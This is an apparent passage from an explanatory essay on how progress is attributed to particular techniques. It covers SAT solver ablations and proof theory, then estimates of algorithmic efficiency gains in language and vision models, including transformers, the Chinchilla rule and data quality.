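The museum shows when SAT solvers improved, but each winner differed from its predecessors in several ways. Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011), in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, tried to separate the techniques' effects by switching them off one at a time in MiniSat 2.2.0. Without clause learning, MiniSat solved barely half as many problems, and the next most damaging change did about half as much harm. Sakallah and Marques-Silva had a stake in this result because they created Grasp, which introduced clause learning to SAT. The three researchers knew of only one earlier attempt to study the techniques in SAT solvers separately, *Building State-of-the-Art SAT Solvers* by Lynce and Marques-Silva (2002).

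### Taking MiniSat apart

Katebi and colleagues collected 1,000 problems from twelve application areas, including hardware verification, planning and cryptanalysis. They reordered the variables and clauses of each problem to make ten equivalent forms, which averages out much of the luck in a single run. They therefore ran each version of MiniSat 10,000 times, for up to 1,000 seconds each time.

They tested four main techniques:

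- **Clause learning** records the cause of each dead end as a new clause. With it off, MiniSat also went back one guess at a time instead of jumping back.
- **The branching rule** decides which variable to guess next. MiniSat's rule, VSIDS, gives each variable a score that rises when the variable plays a part in a dead end and fades over time. Katebi and colleagues replaced it with Grasp's rule, DLIS, which picks whatever appears most often in the clauses that don't yet hold.
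- **Watched literals** make unit propagation cheaper. Older solvers keep a counter for each clause and update it whenever one of the clause's variables gains or loses a value. With watched literals, the solver tracks only two alternatives per clause and ignores the clause until one of them fails.
- **Restarts** drop all current guesses after a set number of dead ends. The solver begins again from the top but keeps its learned clauses and scores.

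They also varied smaller features such as phase saving, where the solver remembers each variable's last value and tries it first next time, and clause minimisation, which removes redundant alternatives from learned clauses.

| Change to MiniSat | Runs solved | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,068 | – |
| No clause learning | 4,837 | 4,231 |
| DLIS instead of VSIDS | 6,932 | 2,136 |
| Random branching | 7,325 | 1,743 |
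| Counters instead of watched literals | 8,409 | 659 |
| No restarts | 8,653 | 415 |
| Restarts at doubling intervals | 8,893 | 175 |
| No phase saving | 8,918 | 150 |
| No clause minimisation | 8,997 | 71 |

The smallest losses are close to the noise. Starting the branching scores at random values instead of zero changed the total by 26.

The measured value of a technique also depends on what replaces it. Random branching solved 393 more runs than DLIS, so VSIDS shows a larger gain over DLIS, the older rule, than over random branching. Katebi and colleagues found this hard to explain. Part of the reason may be that DLIS has to update its counts every time a variable gains or loses a value, which slows the search.

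The loss of 4,231 may overstate what clause learning does by itself. Katebi and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so restarts presumably stayed on when they switched learning off. Without learned clauses, a solver loses its record of what it has ruled out each time it restarts, so it has to complete any proof that a formula has no solution between two restarts. MiniSat restarts after 100 dead ends, then after another 100, 200, 100, 100, 200, 400 and so on. In the first 1.1 million dead ends, the longest stretch without a restart is about 100,000. Switching off learning and restarts together would have been a fairer test of search without learning.

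The ranking also changes from one kind of problem to another:

| Problems (runs) | No learning | DLIS | Counters | No restarts | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit testing (1,000) | 965 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cryptanalysis (300) | 52 | 22 | 113 | 235 | 237 |
| Software verification (1,200) | 336 | 592 | 937 | 754 | 1,006 |
| Term rewriting (500) | 116 | 248 | 346 | 446 | 420 |
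| Network configuration (100) | 0 | 20 | 60 | 74 | 87 |

The totals depend on the mix of problems. MiniSat hardly needed clause learning for circuit testing, but solved no network-configuration problems without it. In cryptanalysis, the branching rule mattered more than learning. Restarts added 415 runs, 252 of them in software verification, but made MiniSat worse at term rewriting. Katebi and colleagues gave more weight to areas where SAT solvers had recently done well, and the solvers in use by then relied on clause learning.

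### Clause learning and preprocessing overlap

Donald Knuth wrote SAT solvers that represent methods from different periods, all in the same style and without hardware tricks. Differences in programming skill therefore matter less when comparing these solvers than when comparing Grasp with Kissat. Fichte and colleagues ran Knuth's solvers on the 200 problems and two computers of the Time Leap Challenge.

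| Knuth's solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking (DPLL) | 6 | 4 |
| Backtracking with preprocessing | 4 | 45 |
| Clause learning | 31 | 98 |
| Clause learning with preprocessing | 31 | 104 |

On the newer computer, preprocessing let plain backtracking solvers solve 41 more problems, but clause-learning solvers only six more. Clause learning added 94 solved problems without preprocessing and 59 with it. The Shapley value, which averages over the two orders in which the techniques can be added, attributes 76.5 of the 100 additional problems to clause learning and 23.5 to preprocessing. The clause-learning figures include the effect of other techniques, since solvers of this type usually also have better branching and propagation.

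The two overlap because they can derive the same facts. One common form of preprocessing eliminates a variable by combining every clause that contains it with every clause that contains its negation. The earlier SAT example had these four clauses, along with "p or q":

- not p, or not r, or s
- not p, or not r, or not s
- not p, or r, or s
- not p, or r, or not s

Eliminating s replaces all four clauses with "not p, or not r" and "not p, or r". Eliminating r then leaves only "not p". Preprocessing derives this clause before the search starts, while clause learning derived it after two dead ends. On large formulas, preprocessing has to stop early because eliminating a variable can create far more clauses than it removes.

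Knuth's clause-learning solver finished three times as many problems on the new computer as on the old one, but plain backtracking finished no more than before. If each extra variable doubles the length of a search, a computer twenty times faster can handle only about four more variables in the same time. But backtracking with preprocessing finished 45 problems on the new computer, up from four. Preprocessing may have taken too much of the 900-second limit on the old machine, though Fichte and colleagues don't explain the jump.

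### Formulas with known short proofs

When a solver fails on a real problem, researchers usually can't tell whether its search is poor or the problem is inherently hard. Elffers, Giráldez-Cru and colleagues (2018), in *Seeking Practical CDCL Insights from Theoretical SAT Benchmarks*, avoided this by generating formulas that have no solution and have a short proof of that. If a solver takes very long on one of these, the cause is poor search.

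They used nine families of such formulas, each in 30 to 50 sizes, to see how the running time grew with size. They also built a version of Glucose with adjustable settings and tested more than 650 combinations, which took hundreds of years of computing time.

Techniques that looked minor in MiniSat decided the outcome on some families of formulas. Removing phase saving had reduced the number of runs MiniSat solved by less than 2 percent, but phase saving was the most important setting for some of these formulas. Frequent restarts were crucial on two families, while the solver did well on a third only with restarts switched off. How fast VSIDS scores fade also mattered. Formulas about ordered sets were impossible to solve with slow fading and very easy with fast fading, but slow fading seemed better on two other families.

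Clause learning had a dramatic effect on some families, while on others the solver performed reasonably well without it. Researchers had debated at a workshop whether solvers benefit from the learned clauses themselves or mainly from using dead ends to guide their guesses. When Elffers and colleagues switched learning off but kept that guidance, the solver still failed badly on some families because it needed the stored clauses.

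These formulas are artificial and all unsatisfiable, so the results don't show how often a technique is decisive in practice. Elffers and colleagues also had to shrink some formulas below the sizes at which the mathematical results apply.

### Why the gain can be exponential

Whether a formula needs clause learning depends on the shape of its proofs. When a clause-learning solver reports that a formula has no solution, its record of the search amounts to a proof in a system called resolution. Resolution has a single rule:

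from "A or x" and "B or not x", derive "A or B".

Here A and B stand for any lists of alternatives. A proof applies the rule repeatedly until it reaches an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Eliminating s and r in the example above used only this rule.

Backtracking without learning also produces a resolution proof, but only a "tree-like" one, in which each derived clause can be used once and must be rederived for each further use. Suppose a proof has a chain of 30 intermediate results, each of which uses the previous one twice. A solver that stores each result needs 30 derivations, but without storage it derives the last result once, the one before it twice, the one before that four times, and so on, for a total of over a billion.

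A different proof of the same formula might avoid the repetition. In the earlier example, where clause learning cut 2,048 dead ends to two, plain backtracking would have done just as well with a better order of guesses. But theorists have proved that for some families of formulas, every tree-like proof is exponentially longer than the shortest general one, so search without learning can't avoid the extra length by changing the order of guesses. One such family describes tasks that have to follow others, much like a scheduling problem.

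In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning*, Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal (2004) gave the first proof that clause learning can overcome this limit by finding exponentially shorter proofs than any tree-like search, even without restarts. They also showed that a slightly modified solver with unlimited restarts is about as powerful as resolution. If a formula has n variables and its shortest resolution proof has s steps, that solver can finish in at most n × s steps.

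The modification let the solver guess variables whose values were already fixed, which real solvers don't do. In *On the Power of Clause-Learning SAT Solvers with Restarts*, Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche (2009) proved that solvers with standard clause learning can match general resolution, up to a polynomial factor, without this modification.

No fixed speedup factor can describe clause learning. On some families of formulas, its advantage over backtracking alone grows exponentially with the size of the formula, so a benchmark can show almost any factor, depending on the sizes it includes. On other families it helps little. Clause learning can't quickly solve formulas that have no short resolution proof, however well it searches. Beame and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the best available solvers for randomly generated formulas didn't use clause learning.

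The theorems show that a short run exists, but they don't show that a real solver will find it. Both results assume that the solver always guesses right. According to Elffers and colleagues, the later one also requires that the solver restart frequently and never delete a learned clause. Real solvers delete learned clauses aggressively, because keeping them all would slow propagation too much. They probably can't always guess right either, since finding short resolution proofs efficiently would contradict widely believed assumptions in complexity theory.

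Atserias, Fichte and Thurley (2011), in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution*, replaced the perfect guesses with random ones. They considered formulas of n variables that have a proof in which no clause lists more than k alternatives. A solver that guesses at random and restarts often has at least an even chance of finishing such a formula after a number of dead ends on the order of

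k² × ln(kn) × n²ᵏ⁺¹.

For a fixed k, this grows only polynomially with n. But it exceeds 10²¹ for 1,000 variables and k = 3, so the result can't explain why solvers finish large formulas within minutes. The result also assumes that the solver keeps every learned clause.

The size of a formula is a poor predictor of how hard it is to solve. Elffers and colleagues note that in the 2017 SAT Competition, a solver took a little over an hour to prove that a formula with 8.9 million variables had no solution, while a formula with 222 variables remained unsolved after 5,000 seconds.

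Proof length also matters only for formulas without a solution, because a single lucky sequence of guesses can find a solution if one exists. In the MiniSat experiment, restarts added 415 solved runs, 303 of them on satisfiable formulas. None of these theorems explains the gain on satisfiable formulas.

### Clause learning before and after Chaff

Beame and colleagues trace the idea behind clause learning to AI research of the 1970s and 1980s, in which programs worked out why a search had failed and added the explanation as a new constraint. Grasp brought the idea to SAT in 1996.

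The museum's results suggest that this had little immediate effect on performance. A solver from 1995, the year before Grasp appeared, solves 70 more of the anniversary problems than Grasp does. Boehm1, which won the first SAT competition in 1992 using backtracking without clause learning, ranks above Grasp on the 2019, 2020 and 2021 problems but below it on the 2002 and 2011 ones. These comparisons rest on few solved problems, but they give no sign of an exponential advance.

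The big jump came in 2001 with Chaff, which combined clause learning with watched literals and VSIDS. In the 2016 slides *Seeking Practical CDCL Insights from Theoretical SAT Benchmarks*, Nordström credits clause learning with an exponential increase in reasoning power and cites Chaff for the "smart engineering" that made it work in practice.

Clause learning needs this engineering because the solver has to check learned clauses during propagation, and a long run can produce a huge number of them. Each one prevents some future dead ends but adds to this work. With counters, the solver has to update a clause of 100 alternatives whenever any of its variables gains or loses a value. Watched literals avoid most of those updates.

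Faster propagation seems to account for less of Chaff's improvement than its branching rule, VSIDS. In the MiniSat experiment, going back to counters reduced the number of successful runs by 659, while going back to Grasp's branching rule reduced it by 2,136. VSIDS saves some time because it updates its scores only at dead ends. The rest of its gain presumably comes from better guesses, because it favors variables recently involved in dead ends.

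Clause learning introduced the analysis of dead ends, which VSIDS needs to update its scores. Katebi and colleagues therefore had to keep that analysis running even when they switched learning off.

Dividing the credit by date therefore gives a very different answer from ablation. Clause learning gets almost no credit by date, because Grasp didn't raise the record on the anniversary problems, while Chaff gets credit for 850 problems. In the ablation, clause learning contributes twice as much as VSIDS and more than six times as much as watched literals. If SAT solvers did improve through one large idea and then many small ones, the large idea was a combination that took five years to assemble.

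### What later solvers added

Researchers have measured the later techniques less thoroughly. *Improving SAT Solvers Using State-of-the-Art Techniques* (Manthey, 2010) reports that developers published most techniques without testing how they interact with other developers' recent ones. SAT competitions reward whole solvers, so their results don't isolate these interactions.

SatELite, a preprocessor that eliminates variables and redundant clauses, is a partial exception. In 2005 its developers entered it in the competition with MiniSat as the search program. The combination won by a large margin, beating entrants that included a 2005 version of MiniSat without SatELite. The museum's step of 456 problems for this solver is less informative, because it compares the combination with BerkMin, a different program. Elffers and colleagues saw no visible effect from preprocessing on their formulas,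 as they expected. Preprocessing works best at recovering structure lost when a problem is translated into clauses, and their formulas had lost none.

Glucose, which won in 2011 and 2012, improved the choice of which learned clauses to delete. Its quality measure, literal block distance, counts how many separate guesses the values in a clause trace back to, and Glucose prefers to keep clauses with a low count. Elffers and colleagues found that the solver ran out of time noticeably less often with this measure than when it deleted clauses at random. MiniSat's older measure, which developers had relied on for years, favours clauses that have recently played a part in dead ends. It did no better than random deletion on the formulas they tested.

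The same experiments show why it is difficult to choose how many clauses to delete. Keeping more clauses always reduced the number of dead ends, but beyond some point it slowed each step so much that the total time rose. MiniSat's aggressive deletion caused timeouts on some formulas that Glucose's settings could handle.

Starting with PrecoSAT in 2009, some winning solvers repeated their simplifications during the search instead of running them only beforehand. Lingeling extended this technique, which is called inprocessing. Because simplification shortens proofs, inprocessing could explain why the gains between MiniSat (2008) and Lingeling were nearly all on unsatisfiable formulas, but solvers also adopted other techniques in those years. Biere and colleagues say it is hard to decide when to run each simplification and for how long.

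The MapleSAT solvers, which won from 2016 to 2019, changed several parts of Glucose. In 2016 they began to alternate between a mode with few restarts, meant for satisfiable formulas, and one with many, meant for unsatisfiable ones. They also introduced a branching rule, LRB, but Elffers and colleagues found no evidence that it is better than a well-tuned VSIDS. Later versions shortened learned clauses during the search, and in 2018 they sometimes went back one guess at a time, as DPLL had.

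The 2016 winner switches its branching rule to VSIDS after 2,500 seconds, and then very quickly solves many of the 2002 problems that remain. The effect is weaker on the 2011 problems and barely visible on later ones. The two branching rules evidently suit different problems, so having both can help more than you would expect from either rule's average performance.

Biere and colleagues suggest that a combination of three causes produced the most recent jump. CaDiCaL and Kissat added local search, which starts from a complete assignment and repairs it by changing one variable at a time. Solvers also began to reset their saved values occasionally and to eliminate variables more aggressively. Local search can find a solution but can't prove that none exists, which is consistent with most of the gains after Lingeling being on satisfiable formulas. Biere and colleagues left it to later work to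 test each cause separately.

The later additions added up to a large gain, even if most of them contributed little. On the 2019 computer, the three modern solvers each finished 90 to 97 more of the Time Leap problems than Knuth's clause-learning solver. By this count, the techniques and engineering that separate Knuth's program from a competition winner improved results as much as the step from plain backtracking to clause learning. The comparison probably overstates the modern solvers' advantage, because their developers had used these problems for tuning.

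Some of the progress also came from using existing techniques differently. Kissat has fewer features than CaDiCaL, particularly for inprocessing, but runs the remaining ones more aggressively. It solves 102 more of the anniversary problems than CaDiCaL.

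## Attributing efficiency gains in machine learning to particular innovations

Efficiency gains in machine learning come from improving the recipe for training a model, which includes the network's design, the training procedure and the data. Comparing an old recipe with a new one means training a model with each, which can take far more computation than rerunning an old SAT solver. Researchers usually express the result as a compute-equivalent gain. They count training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training). If an old recipe needs 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10¹⁷, the gain is tenfold.

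One way to estimate efficiency gains is to fit a statistical trend to published results for many models, which gives a total for all improvements together. The other is ablation, which here means training a new model for each component left out. The two methods give very different results for language models. Trend-fitting gives a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, whereas known innovations tested on small models together give less than 100-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute most of the difference to two changes that help more as training runs get larger.

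### Fitting a trend to published models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, built on a collection of 124 image-classification models, all tested on a standard set of photographs called ImageNet. Their formula for a model's accuracy multiplies two terms, one for compute and one for the number of training images, each squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The compute term depends on

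α₁ + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute),

where α₁ is a constant. The calendar year stands in for every algorithmic improvement at once. By these estimates, one year of progress raises accuracy as much as adding 0.159/0.154, or about 1.03, to the natural logarithm of compute, which means multiplying compute by about 2.8. After repeating the fit on resampled data, they concluded that better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

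They also used Shapley values to divide the improvement from one well-known model to another among algorithms, compute and data. From AlexNet, the 2012 model they used as a baseline, to ResNet50, algorithms account for 65 percent of the improvement and compute for 35 percent. From AlexNet to the much larger ViT-e, algorithms account for 42 percent, compute for 44 percent and additional training images for 15 percent. These shares can't be traced to particular ideas, because the formula represents algorithmic progress only by the year.

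The estimated speed of progress also depends on the level of performance that researchers choose. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88 percent. Old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard enough target, so nearly all of the progress towards it would look algorithmic.

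Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a similar trend to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, although growth in compute contributed more to performance than algorithms did. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post by one of the same researchers, gives a more uncertain estimate based on updated data, with a central figure of 3× a year and a range of 1.5× to 64×.

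The same post describes an objection by Parker Whitfill, calling it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The fit assumes that all labs have equally good methods in any given year. If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, for example, the fit will attribute some of the benefit of those methods to compute. Whitfill argued that the bias could go in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

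A newer estimate tries to separate compute from methods by looking at models trained with the same recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so compute requirements fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

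Each generation contributed only four models, and the estimated gain is 4× a year with the slope from LLaMA 2 but 20× with the slope from LLaMA 3.1. The method also assumes that new algorithms raise b without changing k, so that every improvement is worth the same factor for small and large models. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption may be wrong but that they didn't have enough data to test it.

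### Retraining without one innovation

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that is behind most current language models. Their model had 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, tried several learning rates for each version, and trained on C4, a collection of web text. They then compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

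| Older component | Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm after each step | RMSNorm before each step | 1.87× |
| SGD optimiser | AdamW optimiser | 1.67× |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17× |
| LayerNorm before each step | RMSNorm before each step | 1.09× |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05× |

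The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters during training. RMSNorm and LayerNorm keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, and the position encoding represents word order. No change in the table doubles efficiency, and moving the normalisation step helps far more than changing its formula.

Even these modest gains have a combined effect smaller than their product. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together (the normalisation, activation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule), the expected efficiency loss based on the separate results was 3.55×, but they measured 1.33× from curves fitted to many runs, or 2.7× from individual runs. They compare the ablations to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than in its original car. As with solvers, the remaining parts may be suited to the component being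 removed.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" used other studies to estimate the effects of innovations it didn't test. It estimated that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, improve training efficiency by at most a factor of two. Inefficient ways of dividing text into tokens can raise training costs by 68 percent, but the paper left this out of its totals because historical comparisons are weak. It estimated that the innovations tested in its ablation experiments account for a gain of less than tenfold at small scale, and that the untested ones account for less than another tenfold.

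That is far below 22,000, the total they take from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. This total is uncertain. Halving every eight months for eleven full years would give about 93,000, while 22,000 corresponds to halving about every nine months. But no plausible rounding would bring the total near 100.

### How a gain can grow with compute

An ablation at one scale can't show whether an innovation would help more at another. Suppose that part of the loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and that the rest falls with compute C, as A·C^(−a) for the old method and B·C^(−b) for the new one. A larger value of a or b means that this part of the loss falls faster.

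To find the gain, take a new model trained with compute C and ask how much compute X the old method would need to match it:

A·X^(−a) = B·C^(−b), so X = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a).

The compute-equivalent gain is X divided by C:

gain = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1).

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is 10 percent larger than a, the gain grows with C^0.1. Raising compute a thousandfold then doubles the gain, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2, even though the new method hasn't changed.

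Gundlach and colleagues tested for such differences by training three kinds of model at many sizes: a modern transformer with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, a "retro" transformer with the four older components, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before transformers. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly.

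They set the unavoidable loss at 1.9 for all three and fitted the rest.

| Model | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

For the modern transformer and the LSTM, b/a is 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39, so the gain grows as C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. With the fitted values, the formula gives a gain of about 15 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 37 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is roughly the range of compute in the experiments. At 10²² FLOP, it gives about 3,250.

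The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the benefit of the four newer components as constant across scales. But by the same formula, the small difference in exponent makes the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one grow from about 1.1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 2 at 10²². The exponents are so close that rounding alone could account for much of that growth. Gundlach and colleagues also found little difference in exponent between the two optimisers, though training with SGD was much less stable.

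### Transformers and the Chinchilla rule

The other large contribution came from a change in how labs divide compute between network size and training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so for a fixed budget a larger network must train on less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any additional compute on a larger network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow by the same factor, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. With a thousand times more compute, the Kaplan rule makes the network about 155 times larger and uses 6.5 times more text, while the Chinchilla rule increases both about 32-fold.

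Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change without training any models. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, which predicts loss from the number of parameters and tokens, to compare the two ways of dividing the same compute. Their result implies a gain of about 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost none at 10¹⁹, 3.4× at 10²² and 7× at 10²³. The two rules recommend nearly the same division around 10¹⁹ FLOP, close to the scale that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, and diverge at smaller and larger scales.

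They then combined these results with the ablations and the outside estimates to calculate a total for 2023 training budgets. A 2026 revision of the paper halved that total but barely changed its breakdown.

| | 2025 version | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain, 2012–2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| From transformers and the Chinchilla rule | 2,700× | 1,309× |
| Their share, on a log scale | 89% | 88% |
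| Gap to the estimate of 22,000× | 3.2× | 6.5× |

The revised 2025 version separates the two changes, using the larger budgets of 2025. Of a total gain of 21,400×, moving from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 846× (68 percent on a log scale) and the Chinchilla rule for nearly 10× (23 percent). Everything else contributes a factor of only about 2.6.

The transformer's share would look less concentrated if someone measured the effects of its parts separately. Moving from the LSTM to the retro transformer replaces the running summary with attention (the mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens) and also changes the network's depth. The transformers in the experiments had one layer for every 16 units of width, so they became deeper as they became wider, while the LSTM had one layer at every size. Gundlach and colleagues tried a two-layer LSTM, but it performed worse. They didn't test which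 parts of the transformer produce the steeper slope, so the 846× belongs to a group of ideas that people usually count as one innovation.

### Extrapolating from very small models

The result depends on extending two fitted lines far beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the lines only to runs above 10¹⁶ FLOP. Their largest LSTM had about 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which at six operations per parameter per token comes to about 10¹⁷ FLOP. They therefore fitted the LSTM line over roughly a tenfold range of compute and extended it another hundred-thousandfold.

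Within the tested range the lines fit very well, and the margin of error on each exponent is at most 0.001. But small errors in the exponents matter more the further the lines are extended beyond that range. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.066 instead of 0.067 and nothing else changed, the gain at 10²² FLOP would be about 7,900, and if it were 0.068, the gain would be about 1,400.

That test is somewhat unfair, because changing the exponent alone also changes the loss at small scales, where the experiments measured it. The paper's sensitivity analysis varies the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction. The total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP is held at its measured value, and from 17 to 2.16 million if it isn't. The two large changes account for most of the gain in every case, so the ranking is much more reliable than the total.

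The models' small size could bias the slopes in ways that a margin of error doesn't capture. All the models used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the largest LSTM stored 384 numbers for each, which took up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. The part of the network that distinguishes an LSTM from a transformer therefore had at most 1.2 million. That part would hold most of the parameters in a larger LSTM, and the loss might then fall faster or slower. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule was wrong partly because they made a related mistake, fitting slopes to small models without counting the vocabulary parameters.

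Uneven tuning is another weakness, since thousands of researchers have spent years improving transformers and few still work on LSTMs. The usual recipe for LSTMs included dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorise a small data set. When Gundlach and colleagues removed it, the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. According to the LSTM's fitted curve, achieving the same reduction by scaling would take about eight times as much compute. An LSTM expert might find more such improvements, each of which would narrow the gap. Improvements that also made the loss fall faster with size would reduce the extrapolated gain much more.

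Outside checks exist only for the transformer's exponent. It is close to the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in 2024 with the same tokeniser, but Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with different data. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how LSTMs scale. Epoch AI accepts their result as significant evidence that the benefits of some algorithms grow with scale, but warns against relying too much on one paper and calls for similar experiments at larger scales.

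### The choice of reference model

If efficiency gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with modern mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical in design but trained with more compute every year. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. Both figures are correct, but only the growth relative to LSTMs would look like rapid progress in algorithms.

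This could explain why fitted trends show steady improvement every year without a steady supply of new ideas. The compute used for the largest models grew about 4.2-fold a year. A fit that uses the calendar year to measure algorithmic quality would make the transformer's growing advantage look like continuous invention, although most of it came from applying a 2017 design at larger and larger scales.

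However, scale can't explain every recent gain. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its post although training compute grew little, and considers better data a more likely cause. A lab that wants to train a small model cheaply also gets little from a method whose main advantage appears only at 10²³ FLOP.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed, so their 88 percent is a share of a total that excludes improvements in data, which may be large. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from better data. He cites the new Muon optimiser and DeepSeek's changes to attention as signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more, but he also describes the success of reinforcement learning as partly a data advance, because language models had to be good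 enough to earn some reward before they could learn from it.

The most direct experiment so far supports him, at least for small models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 post, reports on models trained with combinations of seven training recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful text. The researchers used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Because the data varied, they couldn't compare losses and instead used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

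At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12× gain and better recipes a 3.7× gain, so data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain on a log scale. The gain from recipes is similar in size to what Gundlach and colleagues found in their small-scale ablations. The experiment can't test their main finding, because it begins in 2019, when the transformer had already replaced the LSTM.

The gains from data and recipes seem to overlap. If they were independent, they would multiply to about 44×, but the post reports a joint gain of 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years. The post still describes data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. Effects on scores can add up even when compute gains don't multiply, because the same increase in score can take far more compute at one level than at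 another. Noise may also contribute, since each combination in that analysis had only one run.

The benchmarks also favour some kinds of data. They consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and models trained on the Pile, which includes computer code, patents and medical papers, scored lower on them than models trained on OpenWebText. A programming test could have reversed that order. The researchers also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text and need so much text that strict filtering would leave too little.

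Evidence from somewhat larger models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues claim a tenfold gain for their own data set, DCLM. But at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most of the common web collections in that study were within a factor of three of one another.

Counting data would lower the share of the gain attributed to transformers and the Chinchilla rule, but both would still be important. If data had contributed a factor of 12 on top of the revised total of 3,360, these two changes would account for 68 percent of the log gain instead of 88 percent. This is only an illustration, since the periods differ and the gains might overlap. The combined total would be about 40,000, which is more than the 22,000 that needed explaining.

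Part of the apparent efficiency gain from data comes from leaving some of the compute out of the count. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model, with about 3 percent of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so this looks like a thirty- or fortyfold gain, but that figure omits the compute used to train the larger model. Training on text written by other models raises the same problem. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate for this reason and still found fast progress, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

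### Estimates of yearly progress

The main estimates look closer together as yearly rates than as totals. The table converts halving times and long-run totals into gains per year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification, statistical fit | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, statistical fit | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3× |
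| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks, statistical fit | 6× | 1–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | Experiments extended to 2023 budgets, same data | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP, data and recipes | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The ranges aren't comparable. The first two rows give 95 percent intervals, and the third shows how much the estimate varies with the choice of LLaMA generation. The range for Gundlach and colleagues reflects only the 25 percent change in slopes, with the loss held at its measured value, and the last row covers one standard deviation of noise. Small differences in yearly rates also compound. Over eleven years, 2.1× a year becomes about 3,500×, while 2.8× a year becomes more than 80,000×.

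Agreement between such figures can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three widely quoted rates, which imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, have completely different explanations. Two concern training, and the third concerns the fall in the cost of running a finished model, which the post attributes mostly to distillation.

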